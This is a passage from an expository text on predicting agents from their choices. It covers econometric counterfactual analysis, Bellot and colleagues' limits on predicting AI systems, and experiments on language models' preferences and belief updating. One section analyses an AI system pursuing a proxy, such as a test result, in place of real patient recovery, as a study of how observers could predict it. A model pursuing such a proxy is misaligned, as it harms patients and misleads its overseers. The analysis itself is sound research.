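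With more drinks and doors, the observer can run a larger test. Four goals and five layouts make 20 combinations. The observer watches the agent pursue all four goals in one layout, and one of those goals in the other four layouts, which covers eight combinations. If the two-part model suits the agent, and those eight combinations identify its utilities and beliefs, the model should predict what it does in the remaining 12. An agent that has a separate habit for each combination could match the model in the first eight and still depart from the model's predictions in most of the others. The observer would then have to learn its habits one by one.

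## Predicting behaviour in changed conditions from partial knowledge

Even when the two-part model suits an agent, several utility–belief pairs usually fit its behaviour, and they may predict different behaviour when conditions change, as Carol's and Dan's did when the host served alcohol-free wine. To forecast the effects of a change with no close precedent, the observer has to work out what each pair that fits predicts and see where the predictions agree.

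### Safe and unsafe changes when utility is uncertain

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) examines when all the reward functions that fit an agent's past choices predict the same behaviour after a change. The answer depends on the kind of change. The paper assumes that the observer knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the distribution of the random influences on choice.

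| Change | Carol drinks wine | Dan drinks wine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| The host adds a bonus worth 1 for drinking wine | 50% | 50% |
| The host buys a worse wine, which halves each guest's reward for drinking it | 27% | 0.4% |
| The host serves alcohol-free wine | 27% | 99.97% |

The host can predict the effect of the bonus without knowing whether a guest is like Carol or like Dan. Dan's extra 9 for wine and the 10 he loses to the hangover cancel after discounting, and the bonus changes neither amount. They no longer cancel if the host serves the worse wine, which halves only the 9, or the alcohol-free wine, which removes only the 10.

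Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions still have the same consequences. Adding one is safe if it is an average of existing actions in both its rewards and its consequences, such as letting a coin decide between juice and wine. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that very few changes to rewards are safe whatever the transition probabilities are. The observer can add amounts fixed in advance, multiply every reward by the same number, or raise every reward equally. The observer must check any other change to rewards against the actual transition probabilities, and most changes fail this check.

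The observer must know how much utility the bonus adds, so they can safely predict the effect of a £5 bonus only if they know how much £5 is worth to the guest. Economists who study firms can often work this out because they observe part of the reward, such as operating profit, in money.

For the safe cases, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) offers a shortcut, also used by Rawat and Rust, in which the logarithm of each action's probability replaces its reward. This replacement differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it compares policies correctly. For both Carol and Dan, juice gets log 0.73 = −0.31, wine gets log 0.27 = −1.31 and each morning gets 0. Always drinking juice therefore beats always drinking wine by 1, which is correct for both guests.

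The stand-in also predicts what an agent will choose from fewer options, for example after a hospital withdraws a treatment. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to calculate confidence intervals for the agent's resulting gain or loss. They warn that the method generally fails if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. When the wine is alcohol-free, the stand-in predicts that every guest will choose it 27% of the time, which is badly wrong for Dan.

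### Two subsidies and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides each year whether to operate. It pays 9 to enter the market and 5.5 a year in fixed costs, and it gets 10 for its equipment when it leaves. An observer who sees only its choices and operating profits can't recover all three numbers, so researchers usually set either the fixed cost or the value of the equipment to zero. The table shows how often the firm enters when demand is medium.

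| | Inferred cost of entry | Entry now | Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry with a 10% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Equipment assumed worthless | −0.5 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed cost assumed zero | 113.5 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are the same, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But an observer who assumes that the equipment is worthless has to explain why firms enter in some other way, and so infers that the cost of entry is negative. Taking 10% off a negative cost makes entry slightly less attractive, so this observer predicts that the subsidy will reduce entry. An observer who assumes a fixed cost of zero predicts far too much entry.

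Predictions can still be correct after the transition probabilities change if the change affects only a part of the world whose contribution to the reward the observer knows. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made high, medium and low demand equally likely each year, both sets of assumptions correctly predicted that entry at low demand would rise from 73% to 87%. The observer knew the profit at each level of demand and how demand changed over time, and the firm couldn't influence demand.

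Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Scott had assumed that leaving land out of crops costs the owner nothing apart from lost returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced this assumption with data on farmland sale prices. A field's price measures V, the value of owning it in its current state, which the owner's choices can't reveal.

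| | Zero-cost assumption | Land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per acre of planting crops again the next year | $722 | $1,229 |
| Cost per acre of planting after a year without crops | $2,584 | $1,119 |
| Long-run response of cropland to crop returns (elasticity) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Predicted effect of a fertiliser tax on cropland | Rises by 32% | Falls, by half as much |

The two methods give identical predictions for higher crop returns, because the data identify how returns affect the owner's reward, and raising them works like adding a known amount. Their predictions for the tax differ. A year's rest restores the soil and saves fertiliser, so the researchers represented the tax by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of resting the land. Estimated using land prices, this benefit is about $110 an acre. Under the zero-cost assumption, resting the land seems to make planting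 $1,862 more expensive, so the "tax" becomes a subsidy of about $186.

The data rejected the zero-cost assumption, which is a good reason to prefer the second forecast, although it relies on sale prices reflecting what land is worth to its owners. The agreement on 0.57 shows that the disputed assumption doesn't matter for this forecast, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods would share any error in the decision rule or in what they assume farmers expect.

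### Narrowing the range with mild assumptions

For the many interesting changes that are unsafe, an observer can still predict a range of effects. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps every reward function that fits the data and satisfies mild restrictions, such as positive entry costs and profits that rise with demand. A computer then searches these functions for the lowest and highest forecasts. Under fairly general conditions, every value in between is also possible, so the range contains exactly the forecasts that the data and restrictions allow.

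We can do this by hand for the dinner. Let *L* be the amount by which a clear head is better than a hangover for some guest. The guest's choices with ordinary wine imply that

reward for wine − reward for juice = 0.9*L* − 1

With alcohol-free wine, this difference alone determines the choice. If *L* could be any number, the guest might drink the new wine anywhere from almost never to almost always. If the host assumes only that nobody prefers a hangover, which hardly anyone would dispute, *L* is at least 0 and the guest will choose wine at least 27% of the time. The host can therefore forecast that wine drinking won't fall. If *L* is also at most 2, the guest will choose wine at most 69% of the time.

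The same approach can show which assumption a published result depends on. In 2007 Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout compared three ways of subsidising exports and found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and their co-authors confirmed this ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if the amount a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all conditions. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting could be the best option.

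### An agent with known utility and uncertain beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who can see how much utility each result gives an agent but doesn't know what the agent believes about new conditions. They have AI systems in mind, though the mathematics applies to any agent that maximises expected utility. They represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model, which states how each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. Such a model also implies what would happen if someone set a variable directly.

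The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there match the effects that actually occur. This is plausible for an agent trained there for a long time. The observer must also see the results of every decision, so the agent must have tried each decision at least occasionally.

Grounding doesn't determine what the agent will do after a change, so Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

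Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Its utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Uncontrolled | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Uncontrolled | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Controlled | Works | Works |
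| 5 | Uncontrolled | Fails | Fails |

Nobody can see a patient's type, but the records give how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so a grounded system that has no other information about a patient prescribes B.

Now suppose that all the patients also take a second drug, which controls their blood pressure. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4. The other 60% used to have uncontrolled blood pressure, and there are no records of how either treatment works for them once it is controlled. They may differ from types 1 and 4 in other ways, such as fitness, so the system can't assume that they will respond in the same way.

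Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the records perfectly. In one, A would now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so the system would prescribe B. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so it would prescribe A.

### How far apart the treatments could be

The unaffected patients for whom A works make up 20% of all patients, and those for whom B works make up 40%. Each treatment might work for anywhere from none to all of the other 60%. The system's believed success rate is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8 for A, and between 0.4 and 1 for B.

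The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's own model. Its lowest possible value in favour of B is

P(controlled and B works) − P(controlled and A works) − P(uncontrolled) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The lowest gap in favour of A is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest gap in favour of the other is positive. Here both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. Whenever the test fails to rule out a decision, that decision is the best one under some world model that fits the records.

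The system becomes predictable if the second drug changes the condition of fewer patients. Suppose that 80% of patients already had controlled blood pressure, and that A worked for half of them and B for all, as before. B's lead over A would then be at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the system would certainly prescribe B. With these success rates, the observer can predict the choice with certainty if more than two thirds of patients were already in the condition that the second drug produces.

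Knowledge of causes can replace some of this data. If the system and the observer knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, they could assume that the newly controlled patients would respond like the others. The system would then believe that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 100%, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind narrows the limits but does not reduce them to a single value.

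### Imperfect beliefs and the wrong goal

A real agent's beliefs will not match the records exactly, and its goal may differ from the one the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the limits for each of these cases.

| Assumption | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the records exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
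| The system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system pursues an unknown proxy | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the system's probability for any event may differ from the true one by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these limits by trying many random sets of beliefs, which can miss the worst case. Shifting the probabilities by the full 0.1 in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9.

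The proxy in the third row is something the system has come to pursue instead of recovery, such as a test result that usually accompanies it. B scores at least 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on the proxy. But the assumption doesn't limit how often the proxy counts a *failure* as a success, so A might score as high as 1, and the gap could be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. If the proxy also counted at most 10% of failures as successes, A could score at most 0.82 and the lowest gap would be −0.46. An observer predicting an agent with a slightly wrong goal therefore needs to know both how often the proxy misses successes and how often it counts failures as successes.

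An agent may also be unable to distinguish options of nearly equal value. The observer can then rule out an option only if the lowest gap in favour of another exceeds the smallest difference the agent reliably notices. If the lowest gap in B's favour is 0.2 and the agent overlooks differences of up to 0.25, the observer can no longer safely predict B.

### Unknown changes and additional environments

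Suppose the system learns that something will affect patients' blood pressure at a new hospital, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. The hidden factors behind blood pressure may change too, so the system might expect every new patient to be like type 3, for whom only A works, or like type 2, for whom only B works. So the gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

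Even a little information about the change can help. If the system and the observer know that 90% of the new hospital's patients have controlled blood pressure, compared with 40% before, the lowest gap in favour of B for these patients rises from −1 to about −0.55, while the lowest gap in favour of A stays at −1. These limits are conservative, so the system may be more predictable than they suggest.

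Records from several environments help when one of them contains part of the change. Suppose the new patients will have both controlled blood pressure and a low-salt diet, and only 30% of past patients had both. If A worked for half of that group and B for all of it, the lowest possible gap in favour of B is 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.55. Now suppose the system was also grounded in a trial that put everyone on the diet, where 80% had controlled blood pressure and, among them, A again worked for half and B for all. The trial alone gives a lowest possible gap of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which rules out A.

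The observer can take the tightest limit for each treatment from any of the environments, so extra environments never widen the range. But the agent must have accurate beliefs in each environment. A trial whose results only the observer has seen is not evidence of what the agent expects.

### Perceived fairness and perceived harm

An observer may also want to know whether an agent believes that its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define unfairness and harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. By their definition, a decision is fair to a woman, for example, if the agent expects that she would have done equally well had she been a man.

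An observer can learn nothing useful about this belief from behaviour. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of women. The agent might believe that it would have worked for none of these women had they been men, or for all of them, so the fairness gap is anywhere between −0.6 and 0.4. Records for actual men don't narrow this range, because men may differ from these women in other ways that matter. The range always includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is being unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so the observer can't conclude that the agent believes it is being nearly fair.

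Perceived harm is easier to limit. A treatment harms a patient, in this sense, if it fails and the alternative would have worked. The records show how often each treatment works, though not for the same patient. The share of patients harmed must therefore satisfy

lower limit = the larger of 0 and (success rate of the alternative − success rate of the chosen treatment)

upper limit = the smaller of the alternative's success rate and the chosen treatment's failure rate

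Before the second drug arrives, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. A grounded system must believe that prescribing B harms between 0% and 40% of patients, and that prescribing A harms between 20% and 60%. The table of types gives the true figures, which are 20% and 40%. (The theorem as printed in the paper uses the chosen treatment's success rate where the paper's definition of harm requires its failure rate. These limits follow the definition.)

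### What each approach takes for granted

| | Uncertain utility (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues) | Uncertain beliefs (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Any reward function that fits the choices | Visible in the data |
| Beliefs before the change | Accurate | Accurate about the effects of each decision |
| Beliefs after the change | Accurate | Any that fit the data |
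| Decision rule | Noisy choice with a known distribution of noise | Maximises expected utility |
| Setting | Choices that affect later choices | A decision without feedback |
| Result | A test of whether all candidates agree | Limits on the preference gap |

The econometric approach allows the agent to have misjudged the old conditions, but it assumes the agent understands the new ones as well as it understood the old. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that has read the terms of a subsidy. The causal approach allows an agent to misjudge the new conditions but not the old ones, so it excludes the robot that thought a stiff door opened on 70% of pushes. Both approaches require the agent to know that something has changed. Both also treat the records as unlimited, although the econometricians provide ways to allow for small samples.

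When utility and beliefs are both uncertain, a change whose effect was safe to predict may no longer be. Suppose the host's records cover only newcomers on their first evening, before any of them has learned how strong the wine is. The typical newcomer might be like Carol or Dan, who expect a hangover after wine, or like Fay, who values wine at 4.5 and a hangover at −10 but thinks wine causes a hangover only half the time. Wine is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 0 to Fay in total, so if juice is worth 1, she also chooses wine 27% of the time.

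| Change | Carol drinks wine | Dan drinks wine | Fay drinks wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus worth 1 for drinking wine | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A bonus worth 1 for a clear head the next morning | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| Alcohol-free wine, with a label that guests believe | 27% | 99.97% | 97% |
| News that the ordinary wine always causes a hangover | 27% | 27% | 0.4% |

Both bonuses add an amount fixed in advance, which was safe when only utility was uncertain. The bonus for a clear head is no longer safe, because Fay thinks she might collect it even if she drinks wine.

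### From a list of candidates to a forecast

The table suggests that an observer can list every utility–belief pair that fits the data, work out how an agent with each pair would behave after the change, and report only what the predictions have in common. The host can be sure that the bonus for wine will raise wine drinking to 50%. A bonus for clear heads will reduce it to between 13% and 19%, which may be precise enough for ordering bottles. Alcohol-free wine won't reduce wine drinking, and news about the ordinary wine won't increase it. When there are too many pairs to list, a computer can search for the lowest and highest predictions, as in the export study.

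A forecast that every listed candidate supports can still fail if the true candidate isn't on the list. For example, some newcomers may take wine only because they think the host would like them to. An obvious bribe might put them off, and then wine drinking wouldn't reach 50%. It is therefore worth adding candidates that contradict the forecast, even unlikely ones, and checking whether the data exclude them.

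The next observation should be one where the candidates would behave differently in a way that matters for the forecast. If the host plans to switch to alcohol-free wine, telling newcomers how strong the ordinary wine is would be a poor test, because Carol and Dan would react in the same way. Serving the new wine to a few newcomers would quickly distinguish Carol from Dan and Fay. Dan and Fay would be hard to tell apart, since both would nearly always drink it, but the difference between them hardly matters for this forecast.

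In the medical example, the observer could give the second drug to a small group of patients and record how well each treatment works. This would show which treatment is better, but not which one the system believes is better, unless the system also learned the results. A more direct test is to show the system one simulated patient who takes the second drug and see what it prescribes. If it maximises expected utility and treats the simulation like a real case, its choice shows which treatment it believes is better for such patients.

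A friend ordering for a newcomer may have to choose between juice and alcohol-free wine before observing anything more. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three ways of choosing when several reward functions fit. One is to pick any of them. A friend who picks Carol's will order juice, and the newcomer loses 8 if they are like Dan. Another is to minimise the worst possible loss, which here means ordering wine, since a newcomer like Carol would lose only 1.

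The third way, which Lazzati and Metelli favour, is to minimise the average loss across the candidates. This requires a weight for each candidate. Lazzati and Metelli show that spreading weight evenly over all reward functions within a fixed range makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour, so they choose the range to make every policy equally likely at the start. The newcomers' past choices can't supply the weights, because those choices are equally probable under every candidate. If the only candidates are Carol and Dan, the friend should order wine unless newcomers like Carol are more than eight times as common as newcomers like Dan.

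## Separating the two in language models

A person can face a situation for the first time only once, but an experimenter can give a language model the same situation thousands of times. A language model is a program trained to continue whatever text it receives. It normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so the experimenter can change one fact or one prize and keep everything else the same. The experimenter also writes the prompt, the text that the model responds to, and so knows exactly what the model has just been told. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking people what they believe can change what they then do, whereas a model can state its probability in one conversation and make its decision in another.

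But the answers may reflect the role the model is playing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) told a model to answer as various American politicians, and its preferences changed with the politician. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those fitted to its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 with those fitted to its answers as Donald Trump. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

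### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues showed 23 models pairs of short outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which implied state of the world each model preferred, A or B. They presented every pair in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter in both. In such cases, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Averaging over the two orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, which an observer can read as indifference. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

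The fit assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. If a horse's mean is 0.6 above a kayak's and both variances are 0.18, the model chooses the horse 84% of the time. This rule is similar to the softmax policy, but its boosts follow a bell curve instead of a Gumbel distribution.

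Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. If an agent chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, in which it preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, or the reverse. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples did. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when the lottery was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and the prizes were the possible winning candidates.

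These utilities partly reflect the model's beliefs. The model has to say which of two observations it would welcome more, so its answers resemble Jeffrey's preferences between pieces of news, whose value depends on what the agent thinks they imply. In one test, Mazeika and colleagues modelled situations that lead to better or worse endings with set probabilities. Larger models valued each situation roughly according to the endings it was likely to lead to. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making promotion less likely, which suggests that the utility of hard work already includes a belief about its effects.

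The same caution applies to the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The ratio comes from curves fitted to many choices, and it may reflect both how much the model values a life and what it assumes about the people saved.

### Do the preferences hold up?

A utility function that fits one list of outcomes may fail on slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes based on the same list and added three worse and three better versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with a stable utility function should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves never fell. In the GPT-5.4 family, letting the model reason before answering helped, but size did not help consistently:

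| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Small errors can lower the score sharply. Each curve has six steps, so an independent one-in-twelve chance of a fall at each step would leave only 59% of curves intact. Yet a model that ignored the differences between versions would produce flat curves and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, and unusually flat curves. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model has the most coherent preferences. However, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found, with new sets of outcomes, that coherence rises with capability. Fitted utilities look more reliable for prediction when outcomes are far apart than when they are close.

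Utilities that predict a model's choices between A and B may not predict its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices by seven models. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the piece written for the better-liked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since 77% of the time judges preferred the piece written after a plea to try hard.

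In the two-part model, effort depends on belief as well as utility. A language model that doubts the sponsor exists, or doubts that trying harder will win, has no reason to work harder for any prize. The prizes did have some effect, though. When the prize was funding for a harmful cause, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated prize. They may have been reacting to the harmful text itself rather than to the prospect of funding the cause.

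Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on estimating what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These are faults in the models' beliefs about someone else's utility, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

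### Updating on evidence

An experimenter can test how a model updates its beliefs, without knowing what the model should believe, by comparing its answers with one another. In *BASIL* (2025), the model gives its probability for a claim before and after seeing some evidence, and estimates how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The experimenter uses Bayes' rule to calculate the later probability from the other three answers, and compares the result with the probability the model gave.

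*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the probabilities stated by GPT-4o and a Claude model with the calculated ones. They were close, although the differences were statistically significant. In another experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 96% of Claude's treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 1 whatever the prior, so even perfect agreement on such questions would reveal little about how a model weighs ordinary evidence.

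*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any training as assistants, and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models still generally violate the rule when they update within a prompt.

The order of evidence can affect a language model's judgement when it shouldn't. If one clue is ten times as likely when a defendant is guilty as when the defendant is innocent, and an independent clue is 1.5 times as likely, together they multiply the odds of guilt by 15 in either order. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less willing to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect.

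Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 30% and rates a scan as equally likely to look normal or abnormal. It expects to put the chance of disease at 10% after a normal scan and 60% after an abnormal one. The average is 35%, which contradicts the 30%. On medical cases, the models' errors of this kind were typically much larger than those of a statistical method trained on the data.

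An observer who uses Bayes' rule to infer a model's new beliefs will often be wrong. Asking the model for its probability again after each piece of news is safer.

### Do choices match stated probabilities?

A model may update badly and still act on the probability it ends up with. Yamin and colleagues tested this with four models and four kinds of diagnosis, using 200 patients for each. In separate conversations, a model stated the probability of illness and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The test requires no assumption about how much the model minds each kind of error, only that this doesn't vary with the patient's details. It has two conditions:

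- Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice must carry no further information about who is ill.
- As the stated probability rises, choices must shift towards those that are better if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues prove that choices meet both conditions exactly when some noisy utility maximiser who held the stated probabilities could have made them.

Nine of the 16 combinations of model and diagnosis clearly met the condition on shifting choices, one violated it, and six were unclear. All 16 failed the condition on further information, though often by a small amount. Predicting illness from the model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Rounding could cause a little of this reduction, since a model that rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% may still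 choose differently for the two patients.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated the belief as a hidden number *z* and asked how much behaviour it could predict. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision with given stakes. For example, a model might learn that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins four points if the event happens and loses one otherwise. Both imply acting when the probability is above τ = 1/5. The fitted rule was

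log-odds of acting = α + β × [log-odds of *z* − log-odds of τ]

For the most capable models, a rule fitted to decisions in two of the areas, with the stakes presented in two ways, accurately predicted decisions in the third area with the stakes presented in the third way. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet.

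The belief also depended partly on the reasoning that preceded it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for probabilities after each train of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between these trains of reasoning. An observer will therefore usually predict a decision better from a probability stated after the same reasoning than from one stated after different reasoning.

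These results show that one belief can serve several assigned utilities. They don't show what the model itself wants, because the instructions supplied the stakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and co-authors treat the model's stated probabilities as its beliefs and find the weighting of errors that best explains its choices. They can then estimate how much of the harm from bad decisions comes from false beliefs and how much from misaligned preferences. Any error in the stated probabilities will distort the inferred weighting, as Dan's unnoticed false belief distorted his apparent taste for wine.

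Asking a model how often it would choose each option is a poor substitute for letting it choose. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the frequencies a model stated differed from those its actual choices implied.

### Thirty-six characters

One experiment seems to show that beliefs are far harder to infer than wants. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had a language model play 36 characters in grid worlds full of encounters and loot. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify the characters from more than a million recorded steps. The networks identified the motivation correctly 98–100% of the time but the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

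The "belief systems" are moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". They don't specify how likely the character thinks anything is. The experiment compares two kinds of value, so it doesn't show that probabilities are hard to infer. Testing that would require characters with different expectations, for example about how often a chest contains a trap.

Moral outlooks are hard to tell apart partly because they often lead to the same action. A character may help a stranger out of kindness, duty or a wish for balance. Fewer motives explain cruelty, and the networks recognised "chaotic evil" 59% of the time but "lawful neutral" only 23%.

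The numbers also depend on one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, which played every character, not always convincingly. One "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, yet the scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Some of the confusion may therefore come from how the model played the characters. When Starace and Soule applied the same networks to characters played by three other models, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for moral outlooks. They didn't retrain the networks, so the drop shows that the networks transfer poorly and isn't evidence that the other models' motivations are harder to infer.

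### A crossed test

A cleaner test would vary the facts and the stakes independently. For example, a model has to decide whether to clear a field that a river may flood tonight. The field contains bicycles, cars or sheep. The prompt gives either the chance of a flood (20% or 80%) or only some evidence (a gauge reading or a farmer's warning). It leaves out how bad any loss would be, so the model has to supply its own utilities. This gives 12 prompts, and the experimenter runs each one many times.

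If *q* is the model's probability of a flood, *L* the loss that clearing would prevent and *K* the cost of clearing, the softmax formula gives

log-odds of clearing = *q* × *L* − *K*

The table shows invented results for six prompts and what they imply for the other six.

| Information about the flood | Bicycles | Cars | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of 20% | Predicted: 17% | 23% | Predicted: 31% |
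| Stated chance of 80% | 40% | 77% | 94% |
| Gauge reading | Predicted: 27% | 50% | Predicted: 73% |
| Farmer's warning | Predicted: 20% | 31% | Predicted: 45% |

With cars in the field, the log-odds rise from −1.2 to 1.2 as the stated chance goes from 20% to 80%. So 0.6*L* = 2.4, which gives *L* = 4 and *K* = 2. The other results in the 80% row give *L* = 2 for bicycles and 6 for sheep. The other results in the cars column give *q* = 0.5 after the gauge reading and 0.3 after the warning. Because six results determine six unknowns, the two-part model fits those results perfectly whether or not it is right, and only the six predictions can test it.

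They also depend on the decision rule. Smolin and Wilder's rule would fit the same six results, but it predicts that the model will clear the sheep 60% of the time, instead of 31%, when the stated chance is 20%. The experimenter can use the cells with stated chances to choose between the rules, then test the inferred beliefs on the four remaining cells.

Another check requires neither rule. The experimenter tries more stated chances of a flood and finds the one at which the model clears the field as often as it does after the gauge reading. If the facts affect the decision only through a probability, this matching chance must be the same whether the field holds bicycles, cars or sheep. This is like Anscombe and Aumann's roulette ticket, but the stated chance is of the flood itself, so it doesn't matter if the model values things differently in a flood. The check works only if the model accepts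 the stated chance.

Experimenters should take as much care with the wording of a prompt as with its numbers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that models choosing among four directions leaned towards their eventual choice before any reasoning, giving it an average probability of 0.34 instead of the 0.25 expected by chance. Some of this may come from a sensible first reading of the prompt, but some may come from a preference for a particular label, which is neither utility nor belief, so experimenters should swap the labels. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for each probability five times, in separate conversations that don't mention payoffs, and presents the same decision in several forms. At a threshold of 20%, for example, the model may choose whether to pay 100 for insurance that returns 500, or whether to stake 100 on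 a bet that wins 400.

| Result | Does it count against the two-part model? |
|---|---|
| The gauge reading matches a 50% chance for cars but 70% for sheep | Yes, because the belief depends on the stakes |
| The model protects sheep more than cars at every stated chance, but cars more than sheep after the farmer's warning | Yes, because the utilities depend on the kind of evidence |
| Harmless rewording changes the choices as much as new facts do | Yes, as a description of the model beyond one form of words |
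| A simple habit, such as heeding every warning, predicts the held-out cells better | Yes |
| The model states 30% after the gauge reading but acts as if it were 50% for all three stakes | No, but the stated probability is a poor measure of the belief |
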